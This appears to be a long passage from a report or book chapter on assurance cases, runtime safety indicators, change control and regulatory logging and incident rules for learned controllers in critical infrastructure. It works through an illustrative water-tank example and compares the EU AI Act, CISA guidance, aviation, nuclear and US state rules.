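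Many systems, such as self-driving cars, have no simple guard that covers every hazard. A crude guard can also cause accidents, for example by braking hard on a motorway because of a plastic bag. With better perception, the car could detect a hazard earlier and respond more gently. For such systems, an assurance case that doesn't count the network's contribution to safety either fails or ignores the component that does most to prevent harm. Evidence about learned components is also improving. Waymo's crash record is direct evidence about a learned system as a whole, and an assessor who disregarded it would lose useful information.

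Suppose that 20 times a year the intake gate is about to open while somebody is in the channel, and that the light beam misses a person once in 1,000 times. If the assurance case gives the camera no credit, the gate will open on somebody about once in 50 years. If the camera catches 90% of people and its failures are independent of the beam's, the figure is once in 500 years. The improvement depends on both premises, and dirty water splashing over both instruments could make them fail together. An owner who needs the lower risk would do better to add a second beam or a pressure mat, which engineers can test thoroughly. The camera can still get credit for a more modest claim, that with it in place the beam has to act no more than a few times a year. A year or two of records would be enough to check that.

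There is little reason to argue for the network in the tank example, but the owner of a car in city traffic has to argue for the learned part and should accept that the assurance case will be weaker.

### The Nimrod safety case

People who write an assurance case start with the conclusion and then look for support. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. The best-known example did not involve machine learning. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Not long before, BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, which failed to identify the danger.

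*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). Because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, the people who wrote the case assumed that the aircraft was safe, and the work became a paper exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and its customer accepted the work as complete. The waterworks could make the same mistake by treating ten years without an overflow as evidence that the float switch works, even though the water never reached the switch in that time.

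Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, is meant to counter this bias. It requires a case to be indefeasible, which means that the author has dealt with every credible doubt and that no new information is likely to overturn the conclusion. Authors have to build their arguments from established theories and then have those arguments deliberately challenged. For the tank, the author would have to justify multiplying the failure rates as well as cite the risk calculation.

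Explicit defeaters are the main tool for this. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to try to show that the claim is false, and they invited outside experts to attack their own templates at two workshops. This gives somebody the job of looking for problems the author would prefer not to find. It would have helped with the Nimrod's fuel pipes if the people attacking the case had included those who repaired the pipes. It would not have helped with the open hazards, because the people responsible signed off the case even though those hazards were already recorded as unresolved.

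Independent review can guard against this, but only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to find problems and the power to stop the system from entering service. The Ministry hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but the Review found that QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. An owner can test a reviewer by planting a few errors in a draft and seeing whether the reviewer reports them.

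The Review also proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, these would be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk, and written within the organisation that uses them. The new name is sensible because it directs the author towards finding risks instead of demonstrating safety. A case written in-house can still be challenged independently. Operators who know that the outlet valve sticks should write the tank's case, and somebody who doesn't report to them should challenge it. The writer's attitude also matters, though a regulator can't require it as easily as a document. In *Zen and safety cases*, a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

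### Whether assurance cases work

Industries such as nuclear power, rail and defence have used safety cases for decades, but there is little direct evidence that the cases themselves prevent accidents. Those industries also have strict regulators, trained staff and conservative designs, and serious accidents are too rare to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of these other factors. The Nimrod disaster shows that a bad case can do harm by creating false confidence, but not how often good cases succeed.

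The evidence so far mainly shows that people can build such cases for learned systems. Teams have applied AMLAS to the sepsis system, automatic braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alarm and a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Deployment of the prostate cancer system revealed a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed: the software could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then revised its hazard analysis. This suggests that the process can correct itself, but also that the original case was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe the published studies as some evidence of applicability, and their own evaluation is still under way. They leave open how to define precise safety measures for a network and how to justify the requirements for its data.

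Similarly, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022) says that its objectives are based more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use", although several projects have applied them.

Researchers could learn more from experiments on reviewers than from accident statistics. They could take a realistic case such as the tank's, plant errors in it (a shared contactor, an out-of-date flow record, a proof about the wrong version of the guard), and give it to two groups of engineers. One group would review it as usual, and the other would write a counter-case. If the second group found many more of the errors, owners would have a good reason to pay for the extra work. The experiment would not measure how well either group finds hazards the researchers had not thought of.

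## Keeping the argument valid when the system changes

The tank's assurance case covers a specific guard, gauge, pump and town, all of which can change after the tank enters service. Engineers may retrain the network, a housing estate may raise demand, or the forecast supplier may install a new model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without any obvious failure, and lists recalibrated sensors, firmware updates and new users among the possible causes.

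An incident can also show that a premise was false from the start. If the float switch trips at dawn with the outlet valve shut, for example, the owner may find that the maintenance crew does close the valve when the tank is fullest.

### Static and dynamic evidence

Engineers gather static evidence before deployment, such as the guard's proof and the tests of its code, and dynamic evidence during operation, such as this month's flow readings. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) also distinguish "evolution-time" assurance, which means restoring confidence after somebody modifies the system.

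The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The guard's proof covers every permitted level and demand, including combinations that have never occurred, but its assumptions about the town can go out of date. Flow readings reflect current conditions in the town, but those from a mild year provide no evidence about frozen gauges. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* uses an example from aviation to describe a safety case that its owner maintains throughout the system's life.

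### Safety performance indicators

Each safety performance indicator has a threshold. If the measurement crosses it, the owner must treat the corresponding claim in the case as false. The tank's average level is not an indicator, because no claim depends on it.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain how the UL 4600 standard divides indicators into lagging ones, which count harm that has already happened, and leading ones, which give warning of it. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. An owner who waited for overflows would learn very little, since the tank should have fewer than one in 1,000 years. Here are two leading indicators for the tank:

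| | Guard interventions | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tank is seldom almost full | The pump stops when signalled |
| Measurement | Separate episodes in which the guard stopped the pump, per 1,000 steps (about a week) | Seconds from the stop command until the motor draws no power |
| Normal value | 2 | Under 1 |
| Threshold | 8 | 2 |
| Action | Go back to the previous weights and replay each episode | Replace the contactor the same day |
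| Source in the audit record | Output, override, model hash | Command and response, with the motor's power meter |

If episodes occur independently at an average of two a week, chance alone will produce eight or more in a week about once in 17 years. The owner should count episodes instead of steps, because a tank that is almost full at one step is usually almost full at the next. The pump's stopping time supplements the monthly contactor test. If the pump stops twice a day, the owner gets about 60 observations a month instead of one.

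Both indicators depend on a complete audit record, so the owner should first check the entry numbers for gaps. UL 4600 also requires owners to link indicator data to the configuration that produced it. At the tank, the model hash provides this link and prevents the owner from crediting a new network with the old one's track record.

A claim can be false even though its indicator is normal. A network could hold the tank at 8.6 metres every night without the guard ever acting, leaving the tank almost full much of the time. The share of steps above 8.5 metres would be a better measurement. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by looking for losses that no lower-level indicator predicted. If the float switch trips while both of the tank's indicators are normal, the owner needs more indicators.

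Some researchers use indicators to adjust a numerical confidence score for each claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, start from *r* observations that support a claim and *s* that count against it:

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Herd and Heinemann's example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%. (They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may be imperfect.) If the car missed the next ten cones, adding them to the count would lower the belief only to 95.2%. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that raises the belief gradually while the indicator is normal and cuts it immediately after a violation. This makes the belief more responsive,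 but it no longer estimates how often the network succeeds, so it is harder to say at what value the car should stop. They have demonstrated the method only in simulation.

### Automating the upkeep

Engineers often maintain assurance cases by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Abeywickrama and colleagues automated part of the work for an example robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A guard slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. They modelled the robot in PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in a model, and specified properties to check, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

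Whenever an engineer saves the file of properties, a plugin runs PRISM again, extracts the results and rebuilds the argument in GSN. Each property becomes a sub-claim linked to its formula and its result. This removes copying errors and makes the argument less likely to contain outdated results. The researchers also used a second program, FDR4, to check the guard's logic exhaustively and showed that it can never get stuck. Engineers must link FDR4's results to the argument by hand. The plugin covers only the design stage so far, and the researchers leave updates, learned components and monitoring during operation to future work.

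Such automation can miss a mismatch between a property's description and its formula, as one of the robot's properties shows. The researchers describe it as a guarantee that the robot always slows down when radiation is at the warning level. But the formula requires only that, at some point, radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in its slow mode. A robot that ignored the first warning and obeyed the second would pass. A separate FDR4 check covers every reading, but the plugin would still put the weaker result into the argument each time, with the description of the stronger guarantee.

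ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues used on a simulated car with automatic braking, also produces an assurance case automatically. It shows which proof, test or assumption supports each result. One assumption is that full braking slows the car by a stated amount at least 99% of the time. If one part of the car works with a probability of at least *p*₁ and another with at least *p*₂, then both work with a probability of at least

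*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1,

whether or not their failures are related. The confidence levels multiply, so two results that each have 99.9% confidence give 99.8% together. This step does require the two pieces of evidence to be independent.

The guarantees for the radar and the laser covered 35% of the simulated situations, which left all the testing time for the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver could guarantee that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when the researchers tested the car as a whole. The combined method passed 91.55% within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the combined method reached 99.81% after eight hours, compared with 99.61% for testing the drone as a whole. The researchers spent significant time writing the car's proofs by hand, but Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes and a separate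 program checked them.

The 94.59% guarantee applies only to the simulated car and is far too weak for a real one. The method is more useful for showing what a change affects. If engineers retrain the camera network, they need to repeat only the tests, because the proofs about the median and the braking rule remain valid. Vin and colleagues say that only changed components need rechecking. That may be too optimistic for tests, because a new throttle controller would put the car in different positions, where the unchanged camera might make different mistakes.

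### What survives a change

Impact analysis means working out which parts of a case a change affects. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that marks each part for reuse, rechecking or revision. The table uses the same three labels for the parts of the tank's case after engineers retrain the pump network.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
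|---|---|---|
| The guard's proof | Reuse | It holds for any network |
| Tests of the guard's code | Reuse | The guard's hash has not changed |
| Gauge calibration and flow records | Reuse | The network affects neither the gauge nor the town |
| Proof that a higher level never leads to more pumping | Redo | It concerns the old weights |
| The network's record in service | Start again | It belongs to the old weights |
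| Monthly test of the contactor | Recheck | More frequent starts would wear the contacts faster |
| The 5% figure in the risk calculation | Recheck | The new network may keep the tank fuller |

The last row is easy to miss, because the guard's proof does not depend on the network and the case therefore seems not to either. But the 5% is the share of valve closures in which the tank is already almost full and the monitor stops the pump too late. If the new network fills the tank every night and raises that share to 20%, the yearly rate of overflow becomes

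0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002,

or twice the regulator's limit, although the guard is working exactly as before.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an update may need only local checks if the component still meets its interface contract. The new pump network still meets the obvious contract, since it requests between 0 and 0.4 metres per step. But the contract would also have to specify how often the tank may be almost full, because another part of the case relies on that.

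Analysts can also overestimate how much of the argument a change invalidates. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey by Cârlan and colleagues which found that impact analyses tend to do this, so engineers repeat work unnecessarily. The framework proposed by Abeywickrama's group would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and label each with the cost of renewing its evidence. Rerunning a verifier on a small network is cheap enough to do after every update, but sending somebody to recalibrate the gauge is not.

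### Changes approved in advance

A regulator who had to approve every monthly retraining would either delay useful updates or approve them without reading the applications. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an alternative called the predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

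The testing part of the plan covers the data, the retraining, the evaluation and how updates reach users. The FDA recommends that each plan include only a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). A manufacturer that departs from its plan needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

A water regulator could use the same structure. A plan for the tank might contain the following:

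- **Permitted change:** monthly retraining on the last two years of records, with the same inputs and outputs. Changes to the guard are excluded.
- **Tests:** a verifier proves that a higher level never leads to more pumping. In a simulated year, the tank is above 8.5 metres for no more than 5% of the time, and the pump starts no more than 20 times a day.
- **If a test fails:** the old weights stay in place.
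- **Possible effects:** a fuller tank, more wear on the contactor and higher electricity bills.

Under such a plan, the regulator approves a set of tests without seeing the networks that will pass them. If the plan had left out the limit on time above 8.5 metres, the network that fills the tank at night could have passed. Such plans therefore suit narrow components whose effects people can list in advance. It would be much harder to write a useful plan for a language-model agent that manages repairs, since an update could change its behaviour in ways nobody thought to test.

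### A supplier who updates without notice

If the water company buys its demand forecasts from an online service, the supplier could replace the model without telling anyone. The company could not detect the change by comparing hashes of the model's weights, because it does not have them.

CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain the AI in their products and disclose any sign that it can give improper advice. They also recommend that operators keep the ability to turn AI features off. Their recommended vendor requirements do not include notice of a new model, so the operator would have to add that. The operator should also require the vendor to keep old versions, or an investigator may be unable to replay a past forecast.

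A contract doesn't help if the supplier breaks it or forgets. The company can look for changes by sending the service the same 200 past inputs every morning and comparing the forecasts with stored answers. If a new model gives a noticeably different forecast for 2% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the 200 reveals it is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

This works only if the service accepts old inputs and normally gives repeatable answers. It also does not show whether the new model is worse. To find that out, the company has to compare new forecasts with actual demand, which takes longer.

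How much a silent update matters depends on how much credit the case gives the component. The tank's guard does not use the forecast, so a change to the forecast leaves its proof valid, though the company should check whether the tank now spends more time almost full. A change to the camera at the water intake matters more. If the owner has claimed that the camera catches 90% of people and the supplier then changes its model, that figure applies only to the old model. Without that credit, the estimated risk rises from one accident in 500 years to one in 50. If one in 50 is unacceptable, the gate has to stay shut whenever staff are on site until somebody has tested the new model.

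An owner should therefore give no safety credit to a component whose version she cannot identify. The supplier should have no remote access to the guard, even if it gives notice of updates, because an update could invalidate the proof that most of the case depends on.

### Independent review of a changing case

The objection to this is that no independent reviewer checks the case currently in force. A reviewer may spend a month on the first version, but a year later the owner is running the twelfth network, with new test results and different indicators. An owner could also suppress a warning by raising its threshold.

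Owners can address much of this by keeping the important parts of the case fixed and changing only the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby use indicators to check lesser claims, but require that critical claims not come into doubt. If doubt spreads from a lesser claim to a critical one, they consider the case deficient. Abeywickrama and colleagues would similarly automate updates for low-impact claims and keep people in charge of high-stakes ones. At the tank, the owner could replace the evidence under a claim freely, but would need the reviewer's agreement to change a claim, a threshold or the guard. The reviewer could keep a hash of each version, as the regulator does for the log, so that the owner could not change an old one undetected.

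The answer is convincing for a proof that a program can rerun and check. It is weaker for the confidence scores that Herd and Heinemann calculate, because a reviewer who agrees with the updating rule still has little basis for judging whether a score of 0.93 is good enough.

Small changes can also add up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for systems that change continually, in which engineers argue that each version is as safe as the one before. Suppose the test at the tank allows each new network to leave the tank almost full for up to 5% more time than its predecessor did. After twelve updates, that time could have grown by a factor of about 1.8 (1.05^12) without any network failing the test. Engineers should instead compare every version with the one the reviewer approved, and the reviewer should reread the whole case at fixed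 intervals, even if no single change seems to require it.

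## What regulators require designers to build in

The tank's owner can replay a decision only if the controller stored its inputs, and can fit a guard only if there is a point between the network and the pump where the guard can intervene. Designers decide whether to provide these features before the owner buys the system. Regulators can leave that decision to the market, recommend the features, or make them a condition of sale.

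### The case for a requirement

The argument for requiring designers to make systems auditable and verifiable has three factual premises:

1. Nobody can recover evidence that the system did not record.
2. Engineers can seldom prove much about a system that nobody designed for proof.
3. Operators cannot add either property to a system they have bought.

The premise about evidence is nearly always true. If the tank's controller had not stored the false forecast the network received, an investigator could only have guessed why the level fell. Other records sometimes help, but Volvo's modules supplied only part of what investigators needed after the Tempe crash.

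The premise about proof is too strong for ordinary software, as Claude's proofs about existing libraries show. It is also too strong for systems like the tank, whose guard makes a proof about the network unnecessary. It is more plausible for large networks and for physical equipment, such as a pump too small for peak demand. If a sealed unit contains both the network and the motor drive, engineers have nowhere to put a guard.

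Operators can take some measurements themselves. A water company, for example, can record a pump's power use and flow with its own meters. But it cannot see what the software does to a gauge reading before the network receives it, or find out which model weights are running. CISA and its partners report that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They also warn that an operator may be unable to tell whether a vendor's product makes outside connections.

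Regulators could therefore require suppliers to build in only an output that provides the model's exact inputs and hash, and a point where another device can override the command. The operator can then buy the recorder and the guard elsewhere.

A water company could also demand these features in its contract, so the case for regulation depends on buyers being unable or unwilling to do so. A town with one tank has little influence over a supplier with thousands of customers. The value of a good record also becomes obvious only after an accident, and much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the purchase. Building the features in is also cheaper than adding them later. If a supplier spent $200,000 on adding a logging output and sold 1,000 controllers, the output would cost $200 per controller. Adding it later at $20,000 per controller would cost the owners $20 million in total.

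### Cost, performance and trade secrets

The cost argument is strongest for small suppliers, who have to spread the cost of documentation and testing over few sales. EU legislators partly accepted it when they postponed their rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a "significant increase in implementation costs" as one reason for the delay, but it attributes that risk to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Suppliers would have had to build to requirements that nobody had yet specified. This problem justifies postponing the rules only temporarily, and the standards should be written sooner to resolve it.

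Lost performance matters for some systems but not others. Exact repeatability slows large language models but doesn't affect a pump controller's performance. A guard can require a larger sacrifice, as when a tank's owner gives up storage to leave time for repairs after a burst main.

Rules that apply only to learned controllers could also keep worse conventional ones in service. In the simulations of the Danish fjord, the conventional controller kept breaking the limits. A regulator could avoid this bias by requiring the same records from every automatic controller that does the same job.

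Suppliers may worry that an audit will expose their trade secrets. Most of the inputs are the owner's gauge readings, so suppliers cannot claim them as secrets. The weights are secret, but a hash of them reveals nothing useful to a competitor. A supplier could give the owner a hash of every version and deposit the weights themselves with a third party, who would release them to investigators only after an incident. Training data is harder to handle because it may include other customers' records. Investigators could examine it on the supplier's premises, but they would then depend on the company they were investigating.

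### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its design requirements on "high-risk" systems. Those listed in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) include AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows the term "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Improving performance or efficiency does not count. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

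At the water intake, a camera network that stops the gate when it detects a person would be high-risk. The tank's pump network exists to save energy, so it has no safety function. It might still qualify as high-risk if its failure could cause an overflow that hurt somebody and nothing else prevented that. With the guard in place, its failure endangers nobody, so it probably does not qualify. The guard is a few lines of ordinary code and probably does not count as AI. A waterworks that follows good engineering practice may therefore have no duty under the Act to record anything its learned controller does. This is a sensible way to direct effort towards the riskiest systems, but it leaves auditability to the owner.

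The draft guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples classify an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network as high-risk, but exclude a program that forecasts electricity demand because other equipment handles the core safety functions.

Some of the distinctions are hard to follow. An anomaly detector that supports decisions about shutting down parts of a grid is high-risk, but one that warns the control room of a coming outage is not. A program that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability.

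### What the logs must contain

Under the Act, the supplier of a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. A water company that trains its own neural network can be both.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
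- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor it in operation

The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

For infrastructure, the article specifies no log fields. It does not mention the inputs as the model received them, the versions of the model and its configuration, synchronised clocks or protection against tampering, and it does not require enough detail for replay. A supplier could log only alarms and restarts and argue that these were the relevant events. On the night the tank ran low, such a log would have contained a low-level alarm at 06:00 and nothing about the forecast.

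*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people work alongside an AI system, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. By that argument, a control room's log would also have to show what each operator saw and did. This would help an investigator, but it is hard to find such a specific duty in the wording of Article 12.

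Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a supplier that follows an officially recognised one can presume it complies. The international bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025, and European standards bodies have been drafting their own on logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026 the Omnibus still described the preparation of standards for high-risk systems as delayed. CISA and its partners add that international AI standards are mostly written for office computing, so even a finished logging standard may need additions for a pump or a turbine.

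The Act is more definite about how long to keep logs. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a system that learns in service. If the system learned from a faulty gauge's readings in March and the tank overflowed in November, a company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence. The minimum also applies only to logs under a company's control, so a water company whose logs exist only on its supplier's servers may have no copy to keep.

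Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. A waterworks cannot simply stop pumping, so it can comply only if it has another way to run the pump. Article 26 therefore indirectly requires a fallback, which Article 12 does not mention.

### Reporting an incident

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities as soon as they find a likely link to the AI system. The European Commission's *Article 73* text also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

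| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The article gives its wording on infrastructure only as a cross-reference, but the law firm Freshfields spells it out. The word "irreversible" in that wording could exclude a blackout that engineers repair the same evening. The first report may be incomplete, so a supplier need not know the cause within two days. Because the deadline depends on awareness, a plant with poor monitoring may report later than one with good monitoring.

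Many infrastructure incidents will probably be reported under rules other than Article 73 of the EU AI Act. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance applies this to critical infrastructure covered by the NIS-2 directive. NIS-2 requires faster reporting, with an early warning due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. But it is a cybersecurity law, and its reports do not have to identify the model version or include the model's inputs. A software supplier that is not itself subject to NIS-2 would apparently still have to report under Article 73.

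Article 73 also protects evidence to some extent. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. It does not need their permission. The restriction applies to the provider's investigation and does not explicitly cover routine updates or changes by the operator. A controller that learns at every step could overwrite the relevant weights within ten minutes without anyone breaking the rule, so its designer should include a way to stop the learning and save a copy of the network.

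### The delay

The requirements for the listed high-risk uses, including infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)), moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus takes machinery out of this group, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by the same date.

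The Omnibus does not postpone Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus does postpone the rules that define them. Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a controller before the deadline can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A pump controller model first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be entering service in 2035 without the required logging. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. These may include systems at a town-owned waterworks, but there is no such date for systems at a private one.

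The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to avoid improving old designs. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change, a question that will matter a great deal for learned controllers.

### Guidance for operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but more specific about industrial plants than the AI Act. Its example of an audit trail, for a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, covers all operating data, including times, inputs and outputs. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. At the tank, such logs would distinguish the network's commands from an operator's even if both arrived through the same control screen.

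The agencies recommend that every process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance what level of performance will trigger the switch. They should add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI, and keep practising manual operation so that staff can still run the plant without it.

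The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. That advice suits a plant where operators have time to think, for example to review the next day's pumping plan. A person could not approve each response to a sudden fall in grid frequency, so the agencies' advice on safety thresholds and fallbacks is more useful for fast systems.

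According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. The agencies' main reason is that they can produce plausible but false information. Better models will do this less often, but an operator would still need an enormous amount of testing to show that the remaining errors were rare enough. A language model could still draft a repair schedule for an engineer to check. The agencies also call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial use, which is another reason to rely on recorded inputs and replay.

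In the United States, NIST has begun work on a companion to its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The concept note by Sheh and Stanley, dated 7 April 2026, proposes that the companion help infrastructure operators turn their needs into requirements that developers and suppliers can act on. This could let the town with one tank copy standard requirements into its contract instead of writing its own.

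The note covers predictable behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. Its examples include diagnostic assistants that give auditable reasons for their recommendations, and stability controls with "verifiable performance guarantees". It does not define an auditable reason or specify what would count as verification, and it includes a call for industry and researchers to help fill such gaps.

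### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators already require approval before a safety-critical system enters service, so they can ask for evidence that a general AI law does not specify.

The AI Act leaves most aviation matters to aviation law, but the Omnibus requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal builds on the agency's 2024 concept paper, which explains the purpose of recording much more clearly than Article 12 does. Applicants should be able to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. If regulators applied that test to the tank, a log without the forecast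 would fail.

The concept paper also sets objectives for "learning assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in the way a system learns. The objectives cover the training data, the training itself and tests of the finished model. Engineers must then repeat the checks on the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, because it can differ from the version they first verified. Applicants can gather evidence through formal proof or other methods. The paper does not cover reinforcement learning, so it would need to be extended before anyone applied it to a controller trained by trial and error.

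Nuclear regulators in Canada, the UK and the US set out a shared position in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper creates no new requirements, but it advises developers to consider how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and to build on established engineering practice for nuclear safety.

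The binding rules are older and apply whether or not a plant uses AI. Under the standard conditions of a UK nuclear site licence, the operator must have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and must keep records of how it operates the plant concerned, normally for 30 years. An operator that wanted to use a learned controller would have to justify it in that safety case. The operator therefore carries the burden of proof, and the regulator does not need to write a rule for each new technology. This approach works only if the regulator has enough expert staff to challenge the safety case, which a small water regulator may not.

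### US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to report certain safety incidents. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

A law that requires only a report would not have kept the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack available to METR's investigators.

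Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, and must explain any failure to comply with the law and recommend improvements. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. Publishing a redacted copy is a workable compromise because it protects trade secrets while letting the public learn the findings.

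The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. If LaRoche is right about the gap, Illinois requires developers to keep the auditor's conclusions longer than the evidence an investigator would need to check them.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits also measure developers against standards they wrote themselves. A company that never promised to keep its logs could pass without keeping them. New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in its own law but dropped it during negotiations.

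Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, would require developers to preserve forensic records as well as report incidents.

A pump network is far too small for any of the state laws to cover. The laws would matter to a waterworks that used a large language model to manage repairs, because some of the evidence about a mistake would be on the developer's computers. The waterworks should therefore keep its own copy of every instruction it sends and every answer it receives.

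### Who must do what

The table compares the main rules and recommendations. None of them requires a mathematical proof.

| Rule, and who it applies to | Record | Prove or test | Monitor | Argue or report | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: suppliers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, kept at least six months | Accuracy and robustness | Performance after sale | Technical documentation; serious incidents | From December 2027 for infrastructure; older designs may be exempt |
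| EU AI Act: operators of those systems | Logs under their control, kept at least six months | No specific duty | Operation, with suspension if a risk appears | Risks and incidents, to the supplier and authorities | As above |
| CISA and partners: infrastructure operators | Times, inputs and outputs | Tests away from the live plant first | Drift and safety thresholds | Procedures for AI failures | No |
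| Sheh and Stanley's concept note: infrastructure operators | Traceable reasons for recommendations | Testing and verification | Changes outside verified conditions | Requirements for suppliers | No |
| EASA's 2025 proposal and 2024 concept paper: applicants for approval | Data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | Learning assurance | Safety in service | Evidence for approval | Not as a proposal |
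| UK nuclear site licence: plant operators | Operation of plant that may affect safety, normally kept for 30 years | Whatever the safety case relies on | Regular inspection and testing | A safety case | Yes |
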